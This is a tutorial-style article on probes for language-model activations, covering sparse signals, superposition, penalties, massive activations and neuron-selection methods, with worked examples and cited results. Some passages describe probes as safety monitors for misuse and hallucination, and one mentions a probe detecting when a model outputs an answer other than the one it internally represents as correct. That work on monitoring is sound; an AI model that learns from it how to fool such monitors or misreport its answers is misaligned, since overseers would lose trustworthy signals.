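# Small Probes for Sparse Signals in Language Model Activations

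## What a probe is and what makes a signal sparse

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the internal activations of a neural network. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. The label can be almost anything that people can mark in data, such as whether a text is in French, whether a date in an answer is invented, or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's activations contain and at which layer, and developers use them to monitor deployed models with little compute.

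Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Researchers had begun training similar classifiers on representations of language a year earlier, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

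### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Attention lets the vector for "bank" reflect a river mentioned earlier in the sentence.

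Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running sum for a token is its residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of that layer's attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of its feed-forward block. The starting value r⁽⁰⁾ is the looked-up vector. A text of 100 tokens in a model of 30 layers therefore produces 3,000 residual-stream vectors after the lookup, one per token and layer, and a probe can take any of them as its input. The general term for such a vector is an activation.

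The feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector after the nonlinear function. Even the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models for research, has about 12,000 neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version has about 524,000.

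The model stays frozen while the probe is trained because the probe is supposed to measure it. If training could also alter the model, a high score might only mean that the training had put the information there. Freezing the model also keeps its answers unchanged. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary linear probes, which left the model's answers as they were, with probes that came with low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to the model's weights. The adapters improved detection, but without a penalty to restrain them, they changed the answers substantially.

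Because the model is frozen, the probe also takes little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on Google's Gemini models that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes its activations in any case, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

### The linear probe and its loss

A linear probe gives every coordinate of the activation a weight, adds up the weighted values, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

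p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all coordinates, and b is a constant called the bias. The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

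Training needs labelled examples, with y = 1 for a positive and y = 0 for a negative. For each example the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and the training procedure looks for the w and b that make the total loss as small as possible. Confident mistakes cost the most. With natural logarithms, a probe that gives a negative example p = 0.5 pays 0.69, and one that gives it p = 0.99 pays 4.6. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. If a linear probe does badly, then, the likely causes are the activations, the labels, the amount of data or the limits of a linear rule, and not an unlucky training run.

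Suppose a probe for French is applied to the sentence "Le vote aura lieu demain". The model splits the sentence into tokens and computes activations, and the probe takes as input the last token's activation at a chosen layer. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but this example uses four and assumes the probe's weights have already been trained.

- Activation: h = (2.0, −0.5, 1.0, 0.3)
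- Weights and bias: w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0), b = −1.0
- Weighted sum: 2.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 − 1.0 = 0.9
- Score: σ(0.9) ≈ 0.71

With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe labels the sentence French. The loss on this example is −log 0.71, or about 0.34. If the sentence had been English with the same activation, the loss would have been 1.24, and a training step would have shifted the weights to lower the score.

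Researchers differ in which layer they use. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model, while Obeso and colleagues use one about 95% of the way through. Each token in the sentence has its own activation, so researchers must also choose a rule for combining them, which is called pooling.

### Few units, few tokens, few inputs

In work on probes, "sparse" can mean that few units carry a signal, that the signal appears at few tokens, or that few inputs contain it. What counts as noise differs in each case.

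A signal can be sparse in the sense that few units carry it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched Pythia models for single neurons that respond to one property of the text. They found one that takes large values on French and small values on nearly everything else. They tested such neurons by setting them to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed it on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was 0.2%, so the larger model depended far less on any one neuron.

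The noise comes from the thousands of other neurons in the layer, which vary with topic, punctuation and much else. In a limited sample, some of them will differ between French and English texts by chance. A probe that gives weight to those neurons picks up their variation along with the signal. One remedy is a k-sparse probe, which can use at most k neurons. Even the French neuron is slightly noisy, because it also responds to French names in English text.

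A signal can be sparse because it appears in only a **few tokens**. For example, a model might write several paragraphs about a court case, nearly all of them correct, but invent the name of one witness. Obeso and colleagues built probes for this kind of error that score each token as the model writes. The signal may be in only part of a name or phrase. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong.

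The correct tokens around the error are noise, and averaging the scores over the whole answer can hide the error. If the false token scores 0.95 and the other 499 score 0.05 each, the average is 0.052, barely above the 0.05 it would be with no error. The correct tokens also cause trouble in training, because a probe can achieve a low total loss by scoring every token near zero. To counter this, Obeso and colleagues gave ten times the weight to tokens inside the entities they had labelled, such as names and dates. The labels were noisy too. They came from a language model with web search, which missed about a fifth of the errors planted in a test and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

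A signal can be sparse because **few inputs** contain it. For example, only one in thousands of requests to a chatbot might ask for working attack code. The signal in that request may be strong and spread over many neurons and tokens, but harmless requests are so numerous that even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. In the cyber domain, the most important noise comes from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests look very similar to common and valuable requests for help with defence, and somewhat like everyday coding questions.

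The signal can also be rare in the training data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam with as few as one positive example against 1,750 negatives. With so few positives, a probe can learn anything they happen to share, such as a topic or a greeting, instead of the signal.

The categories overlap in practice. A harmful instruction may appear in few inputs and occupy only two lines of a very long prompt, which makes it rare among both inputs and tokens.

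### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Finding sparse signals would be easy if every feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is French") had its own neuron. Some neurons, like the French one, are monosemantic, meaning they respond to only one feature, but most are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated features.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in small artificial networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored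 all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Some algebra shows what this costs. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, set out the usual assumption that an activation x is approximately a sum of feature vectors, x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …, in which only a few of the strengths α differ from zero. Let each feature vector have length 1. Measuring feature j along its own direction then gives

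fⱼ·x ≈ αⱼ + Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the strength of feature j. The rest is interference, which vanishes only if the other active features are at right angles to feature j or happen to cancel out. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an absent feature appears to have strength 0.31 whenever its neighbour is fully present. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so in spaces with many dimensions, little interference builds up if few features are active at a time.

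Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like the same arrangement in real language models. They searched for neurons that respond to two-word terms such as "social security" but not to either word without the other. Many neurons separated the terms almost perfectly in the probing data, but on a much wider body of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Yet the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination observed, because few other phrases activated all three. A signal can therefore be sparse, in that it needs only three neurons, even if none of the three is dedicated to it.

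Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cite work where such neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for all the features.

### Why neurons suit sparse selection

Choosing a few coordinates only makes sense if each coordinate means something on its own. There is reason to expect this of neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This sets the neuron axes apart from all other directions and makes features more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The alignment is not guaranteed, since some neurons are polysemantic.

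The residual stream has no such function. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains the consequence with a thought experiment. If we rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, the model computes exactly the same function. Every coordinate holds different numbers, though, so the original coordinates cannot have been special. A feature in an arbitrary direction spreads over all d coordinates and contributes about 1/√d of its size to each. The model studied in the paper had d = 1,280, so each coordinate gets about 3%. A probe restricted to five coordinates would miss nearly all of such a feature, but one that can use all 1,280 could detect it easily.

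Real models depart from this picture somewhat, because a few residual-stream coordinates take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other. The three researchers ruled out several causes and tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Follow-up experiments on a 12-million-parameter model, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, support this explanation, since the extreme coordinates did not appear when a simpler algorithm replaced Adam. Extreme values alone do not make a coordinate a good detector for any particular feature, so the general advice to select among neurons still applies.

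Arora and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence of how much the choice of coordinates matters. They asked how many units of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, are needed to make a verb agree with its subject. The sets of neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the feed-forward block's output, where the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost fully. This set was as compact as the one found with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into a few learned features. The experiment concerns the units that drive a behaviour, which need not be the best ones for a probe.

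### Counting a probe's errors

Suppose a probe screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and flags every request that scores above its threshold.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 198 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 9,702 (true negatives) |

The usual measures follow from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
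| Accuracy | Share of all requests labelled correctly | 9,792 / 10,000 = 97.9% |
| Precision | Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 90 / 288 = 31% |
| Recall | Share of harmful requests flagged | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.46 |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests flagged | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
| False negative rate | Share of harmful requests missed | 10 / 100 = 10% |

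Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a probe that never flagged anything would reach 99% and beat the one in the table. Precision is more informative, but unlike some measures, it depends on how common harmful requests are. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the probe in the table would have a precision of 98% with the same recall and false positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, tested their probes on balanced sets, although the training data held far more negatives than positives.

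One of these is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so computing it requires the scores themselves. The example contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. If the harmful request has the higher score in 950,400 of them, the AUC is 0.96. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A high AUC can therefore hide low recall at low false positive rates. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached an AUC of 0.87 on long answers, but at a false positive rate of 10% it caught only 65% of the invented entities. For a monitor, recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is usually more useful than AUC.

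Detection rates and false-positive rates can also have different units. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign traces in the validation data. A trace is the whole record of an AI agent's work on a task, and a chunk is a piece of it. Because the first percentage is of chunks and the second is of traces, they cannot go into one table of counts like the one above.

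## How a linear probe's weights cancel noise

A coordinate may have a large weight in a linear probe because it varies with the label, or because it contains the same noise as another coordinate and subtracting it from that coordinate leaves a cleaner signal.

Suppose that one neuron responds both to French and to legal language, and that another responds only to legal language. Let s be the signal, +1 for French and −1 for English. Let n be the amount of legal language compared with the average, which is independent of s. The two neurons then have the values

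x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

and a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)n

The noise cancels if w₂ = −w₁, so the best probe is x₁ − x₂, which equals s. The two weights are equal in size, although x₂ alone contains no information about the language. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and half the texts are French, a probe that uses only x₁ labels 69% of texts correctly, while x₁ − x₂ labels all of them correctly.

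The equations come from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where x₁ and x₂ are two channels of a brain recording and n is a disturbance such as the heartbeat.

### Three ways to choose the weights

The simplest probe uses the difference of the class means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. In the example, μ₊ = (1, 0) and μ₋ = (−1, 0), so w = (2, 0). The probe gives x₂ no weight, so none of the noise cancels, and the probe is right 69% of the time.

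Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for the noise:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how strongly two coordinates vary together. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 5 (1 from the signal and 4 from the noise), x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix,

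Σ = [5, 4; 4, 4], Σ⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 1.25], w = (2, −2)

This is x₁ − x₂ again, apart from a factor of 2 that does not affect the labels. Textbooks usually replace Σ with the within-class covariance, which gives the same direction whenever that matrix has an inverse.

Logistic regression, the probe from the previous section, has no such formula. Training changes its weights in small steps, each proportional to the sum of (y − p)h over the training examples. If all weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for every text, and with classes of equal size the first step is along the difference of means. After that step, an English legal text with n = 3 has the activation (2, 3) and scores too high, so the next step subtracts a multiple of (2, 3), which pushes w₂ below zero. A French text with n = −3 has the activation (−2, −3) and scores too low, so the step adds a multiple of (−2, −3), which also lowers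 w₂. The weights gradually turn towards (1, −1). If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression and LDA approach the same direction as the amount of data grows, but logistic regression does not depend on that assumption.

LDA requires estimating Σ, which is difficult. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse. One remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies the LDA correction within 200 of these components.

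Discarding the other components can have little effect on a probe's performance. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), limiting a mean-difference probe to 64 components changed its AUC by less than one percentage point. That result may not hold for LDA or logistic regression, because the direction that cancels the noise can have very little variance. In the example with two neurons, the first principal component is close to x₁ + x₂, and a probe limited to it labels only 60% of texts correctly.

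### From weights to an activation pattern

Someone who saw only the weights (1, −1) might conclude that both neurons respond to French. Haufe and colleagues warn against this kind of inference in brain research, where a surgeon who treated classifier weights as a map could cut in the wrong place. The weights are a recipe for extracting the signal. To find out where the signal is, we need the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each coordinate varies with the probe's score. For a probe with one output, the conversion is

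a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The score has a variance of 1, so the pattern is a = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

A neuron's weight can even have the opposite sign to its response to the signal. If the second neuron also responded weakly to French, with x₂ = s/2 + n, the best probe would still be x₁ − x₂, which would now equal s/2. The weight of x₂ would be negative although x₂ rises with the signal. The pattern would be (2, 1), which matches the signs and proportions of the two neurons' responses to the signal.

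Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion from weights to patterns on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a distractor 60%. The weights of a logistic probe without a penalty had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. The patterns computed from the probes' weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

The gap is just as wide in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from the models' step-by-step reasoning would produce the correct answer when inserted into runs where the model had to answer at once. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.30 for Llama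 and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern and the difference of class means pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99.

For LDA, the pattern is exactly the difference between the class means, because multiplying the weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) by Σ gives μ₊ − μ₋. Anyone with labelled data can therefore estimate the pattern by subtracting the class means. Multiplying the weights by Σ is more useful to someone who has an existing probe and unlabelled activations, because it needs no labels. The probe must be accurate, since noise left in its score also ends up in the pattern.

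The best direction for detecting a property can be a poor one for changing a model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wanted an image classifier to recognise birds without relying on the background, so they penalised it during training for using a direction that represented the background. Accuracy on the group of images it classified worst stayed near 61–63% when they used the LDA direction, but was above 94% when they used the difference of means. The LDA direction detects the background well partly because it gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. Those coordinates also contain background information, which the classifier could keep using.

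A weakness of the difference of means is that it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such differences for six properties. In Qwen3-235B, one component accounted for 96.1% of the variation among them, apparently because all six reflected the fact that the prompt had been modified. The trained probes' weights were nearly orthogonal to one another, and the paper concludes that the probes reveal structure that the differences of means miss.

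Dissimilar weights are weak evidence for that, however. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examined how well probes trained in one domain work in another. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in AUC. A version that takes the covariance of the test data into account explained 98%:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Two probes can have different weights on thousands of coordinates and still give nearly the same scores if the activations hardly vary in those coordinates.

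### What L2 and L1 penalties do

In the example with two neurons, x₁ − x₂ makes no mistakes, so logistic regression can lower its loss by multiplying both weights by 10, and lower it again by multiplying them by 100. The weights would grow without limit. The same thing happens in almost any dataset with more coordinates than examples, even if the labels are random, because some combination of coordinates will fit them. A penalty prevents this by adding a cost for large weights:

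L2: loss + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …)

L1: loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that works best on data held out from training. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, used an L2 penalty and tried eight values of λ between 0.0001 and 1,000.

The difference between the penalties is easiest to see with half the mean squared error as the loss, and with uncorrelated coordinates that all have a variance of 1. If cⱼ is the correlation between coordinate j and the label, the best weights are

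L2: wⱼ = cⱼ / (1 + λ)

L1: wⱼ = sign(cⱼ) · max(|cⱼ| − λ, 0)

L2 regularization shrinks every weight by the same factor, so nonzero weights stay nonzero. L1 regularization moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, so coordinates with weak correlations end up with a weight of zero.

When coordinates share noise, an L2 penalty also turns the probe towards the difference of means. For squared error, it has the same effect as adding λ to every variance in Σ. In the example, the weights become proportional to (4 + λ, −4). At λ = 4 the ratio is 1 to −0.5, half the noise remains, and accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. As λ grows further, the relative weight of x₂ approaches zero. An L1 penalty removes x₂ once λ reaches 0.44, which reduces accuracy to 69%.

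With real data, the penalty is usually worth this loss. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used probes with a strong L2 penalty to detect environmental, social and governance topics in financial texts. They had 2,000 labelled sentences per topic, fewer than the coordinates in one activation. They trained a probe on nearly every layer and combined the scores. The best results were 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points below those of classifiers fine-tuned for the task.

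Neither an L1 nor an L2 penalty makes the weights match the signal's true pattern across channels. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the correlation between the weights and that pattern rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. The penalised probes still put large weights on a group of channels that contained the distractor and no signal.

### How sparsity reduces the need for labels

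L1 suits a signal in few coordinates because it can find them with relatively few labelled examples. If the best probe has k non-zero weights among d coordinates, the number of examples needed grows roughly with k log(d/k) instead of with d. This standard result in statistics assumes that the coordinates are not strongly correlated, the noise is moderate, the non-zero weights are not too small and λ has a suitable value. For k = 10 and d = 12,000, k log(d/k) is about 71, and doubling d adds only 7. The number of examples needed is a multiple of k log(d/k) that depends on the noise.

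The logarithm reflects how slowly the risk of a chance match grows with the number of coordinates. With 200 examples and 12,000 irrelevant coordinates, the largest correlation between an irrelevant coordinate and the label will be about 0.3. Doubling the number of coordinates to 24,000 raises it only slightly. A value of λ just above that level removes nearly all the irrelevant coordinates and keeps one with a true correlation of 0.6.

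An L2 penalty cannot benefit from sparsity in this way. If we rotated the activations so that the signal spread over every coordinate, an L2 probe would give the same scores. In the worst case, the number of examples an L2 probe needs grows with d. But real activations can be far from this worst case. In the data used for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The practical advantage of L1 may therefore be much smaller than the formulas imply.

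Correlated coordinates weaken the argument for L1. If two neurons are near-copies of each other, L1 tends to keep one and drop the other, and training on a new sample may reverse the choice. This barely affects the probe's accuracy, but it makes the list of selected neurons unreliable.

L1 can also select a coordinate that the best probe does not need. Suppose the label depends equally on two uncorrelated coordinates, and a third has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. One unit of weight on the third coordinate partly substitutes for 0.6 units on each of the other two, and it adds 1 to the L1 norm instead of 1.2. L1 therefore gives the third coordinate some weight even with unlimited data, as long as λ is small but not zero.

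Shared noise is a more basic problem. The k in the formula counts the weights that the best probe needs, which can be far more than the number of coordinates that carry the signal. In the example with two neurons, the signal is in one coordinate but the best probe needs two. If a neuron shares noise with hundreds of others, canceling that noise may take hundreds of weights. Probes that limit the number of weights directly have the same problem.

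### Massive activations

Penalties and class means both depend on the scale of the coordinates, so the few residual-stream coordinates with extreme values, called massive activations, can distort them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a handful of such coordinates, 10 to 100 times larger than the median, in every transformer it examined. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reported that the largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000.

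*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they persist until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block in the second layer creates them and the one in the 31st cancels them. They appear at only a few tokens, and the affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed ratios. The activation at those tokens is almost constant, so it contains little information about the text.

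Researchers have not settled whether models need massive activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing how the model normalises its activations, without making the model worse at predicting text. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the extreme values reappeared inside it. Either way, massive activations are common in the models people probe today.

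High-variance coordinates that are unrelated to the label can ruin a mean-difference probe. Suppose one such coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000. With 100 examples per class, its two class means will typically differ by about 140 by chance. If the real signal is a difference of 1 in each of 100 ordinary coordinates, its total length is only 10, so the probe would point almost entirely along the useless coordinate.

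The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate with its mean mⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ in the training data:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ) / σⱼ

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used a mean-difference direction to identify which answer to a multiple-choice question a model represents as correct, even when it outputs a different one. On Gemma-3, standardising raised the accuracy from 0.389 to 0.735, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

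Standardising the coordinates doesn't change the predictions of LDA or of logistic regression without a penalty, because the weights can compensate for any change of scale. It does matter when the probe has a penalty. Without standardising, a coordinate with values in the thousands is penalised very little, because it needs only a tiny weight to affect the score.

For a mean-difference probe, standardising amounts to dividing each weight by the variance σⱼ². This is LDA with all the covariances set to zero, so it corrects for scale but cannot cancel shared noise. In the two-neuron example, x₂ would still have a weight of zero. Standardising also changes the direction of the weights, so ablation tests can be misleading if researchers do not convert the weights back.

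Another option is to remove the extreme values, most simply by leaving out the first token, where they often occur. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lay along a single direction. Without the first token, the share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was still 99.7%. For a model like Qwen, one can delete the affected coordinates or project out the dominant direction. A coordinate with equal class means may still help to cancel noise, as x₂ does. Comparing the probe's accuracy on held-out data with and without the coordinate shows whether removing it hurts.

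## Picking out a few neurons

Training a k-sparse probe means minimising the loss on the condition that at most k of the weights differ from zero. For any given set of k neurons this is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes little time. The hard part is choosing the set, because a layer with d neurons contains

C(d, k) = d! / (k! (d − k)!)

different sets of size k. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a layer has 16,384 neurons, which gives 7.3 × 10¹¹ sets of three and 9.8 × 10¹⁸ sets of five. A computer that fitted a million probes per second would need eight days to try every set of three and about 300,000 years to try every set of five. The problem is also NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly on every dataset.

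The k neurons that do best individually are not always the best k to use together. In the earlier example, the two neurons were x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal for French and n is legal language, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose there is also a third neuron, x₃ = s + m, where m is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. On its own, x₁ labels 69% of texts correctly, x₃ 66%, and x₂ only 50%, which is no better than guessing. The two best individual neurons, x₁ and x₃, together reach 74%, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, which reaches 100%.

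### Selection methods

Gurnee and colleagues describe several ways to choose the neurons. With each method, they then fit a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons to set the weights.

The simplest method ranks neurons by the difference between their class means, |μ₊ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ|, and takes the top k. This favours neurons with large values, whether or not they are reliable. The F-statistic corrects for that by comparing variation between the classes with variation within them, but it gave almost identical results.

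Mutual information measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(xⱼ; y) = H(y) − H(y | xⱼ)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(y | xⱼ) is the uncertainty that remains once the neuron's value is known. With classes of equal size, H(y) is 1, so a neuron that determines the label scores 1. Mutual information also detects relationships that the difference in means does not. If a neuron is at +1 or −1 equally often on French text and at 0 on English text, its mean difference is zero but its mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe on that neuron alone would still give it no weight.

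Such neurons can occur in Llama and Gemma models because their gated feed-forward blocks let a neuron take large values of either sign. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features.

Mean difference and mutual information both score each neuron in isolation, so both give x₂ a score of zero. L1 ranking instead fits one logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all the neurons and takes the k with the largest absolute weights. Fitting the neurons together lets x₂ get a nonzero weight for cancelling noise.

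L1 selects irrelevant neurons along with the relevant ones. In *Sparse Classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) simulated data with 1,000 features, of which 30 determined the label. As the number of examples grew, L1 found all 30 but kept selecting irrelevant ones too, while an exact search eventually selected only those 30. On real data from lung cancer patients, L1 used 171 of 14,858 genes to tell two types of tumour apart. The exact search used 50, and its AUC was only slightly lower (0.982 against 0.987).

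Adaptive thresholding narrows down a large set of neurons in stages. It fits a probe with L1 and L2 penalties, keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute weights, fits a new probe to them, and repeats with a smaller k each time. Refitting helps when two neurons are near-copies and split a weight between them, because after one is dropped, the other can take over its share. But a dropped neuron never returns, even if it would have been useful later. A single run produces a probe for each value of k, so the method suits studies that compare many values.

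### Optimal search by cutting planes

Unlike these methods, optimal sparse probing can prove that its set of neurons is the best. It uses an algorithm from Bertsimas and colleagues that rules out most sets without fitting a probe to them.

Let s be a list of d zeros and ones that marks the chosen neurons, and let c(s) be the lowest loss, including an L2 penalty, that a probe on those neurons can reach. The function c is convex if we also allow values between 0 and 1. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so for any set sᵢ that we have already tried,

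c(s) ≥ c(sᵢ) + ∇c(sᵢ)·(s − sᵢ)

Each fitted probe therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. The algorithm uses these bounds, called cuts, as follows:

1. Start with a reasonable set, such as the one from L1 ranking, fit a probe to it and compute its cut.
2. Find the set of at most k neurons for which the cuts so far allow the lowest loss. A standard integer-programming solver can do this.
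3. Fit a probe to that set and add its cut to the list.
4. Repeat until the lowest loss that the cuts allow equals the loss of the best set found. No other set can then do better.

The slope of c for neuron j shows why this is efficient:

∂c/∂sⱼ = −(γ/2)(Σᵢ αᵢxᵢⱼ)²

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of neuron j on example i, and γ is larger when the L2 penalty is weaker. For logistic regression, αᵢ is the current probe's error, p − y, on example i. The slope is steep for neurons that vary with the errors. A probe on x₁ alone scores English legal texts too high, so its errors vary with n, and the cut shows that x₂ might help.

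More data makes the search faster. In one set of simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, the number of cuts fell from thousands to fewer than 20 as the number of examples rose from 100 to 1,300.

Gurnee and colleagues compared all the methods except adaptive thresholding on their own datasets. The table shows the average F1 on held-out data, using the best layer for each model and feature.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
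|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mean difference comes within 0.01 of optimal sparse probing at k = 3 and takes less than 1% as long. At k = 8, L1 ranking does better than optimal sparse probing. One reason is that the optimal search was limited to 60 seconds and often reached that limit at larger values of k. It also needed a fairly strong L2 penalty to finish quickly, and its results are proven optimal only for that penalty.

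A more serious limit is that the search covered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, while the other methods could choose from 1,024. A neuron like x₂, whose class means are equal, would be excluded before the search began. The selected set is therefore guaranteed to be optimal only among sets drawn from those 50 neurons, and only if the solver finished in time.

### Over 100 features in seven models

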